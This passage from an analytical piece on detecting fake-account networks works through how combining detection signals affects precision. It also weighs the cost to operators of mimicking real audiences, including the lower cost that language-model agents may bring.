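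Combining signals also helps when bots are rare, as long as the signals wrongly flag different people. Suppose a platform flags an account only if two tests both flag it, and each test catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 5% of people. If the errors are independent, the platform flags 81 of the 100 bots and about 25 of the 9,900 people, and precision rises from 15% to 76%. If half of the people flagged by one test are also flagged by the other, the platform flags about 248 people, and precision is only 25%. Co-reshares and synchronised timing could easily both flag the members of a fan club. A sudden change in an account's behaviour, or evidence that it has been sold, is more likely to add new information.

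Supporters of cascade methods can reply that an operator who avoids all these signals has to imitate a real audience, which takes a lot of work. Real readers ignore most of an author's posts, sleep at different hours and mostly reshare other authors. If each fake account reshares nine unrelated posts for every client post, an order of 1,000 reshares takes 10,000 actions. The accounts also have to last long enough to build a believable history.

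The argument works best against large, cheap operations, such as a seller who delivers the same 1,000 accounts to every customer. It is weaker against language-model agents, because Di Marco and colleagues expect these models to make it cheaper to produce convincing content and interact at scale. It hardly applies to services whose customers trade retweets, because those customers are real people.
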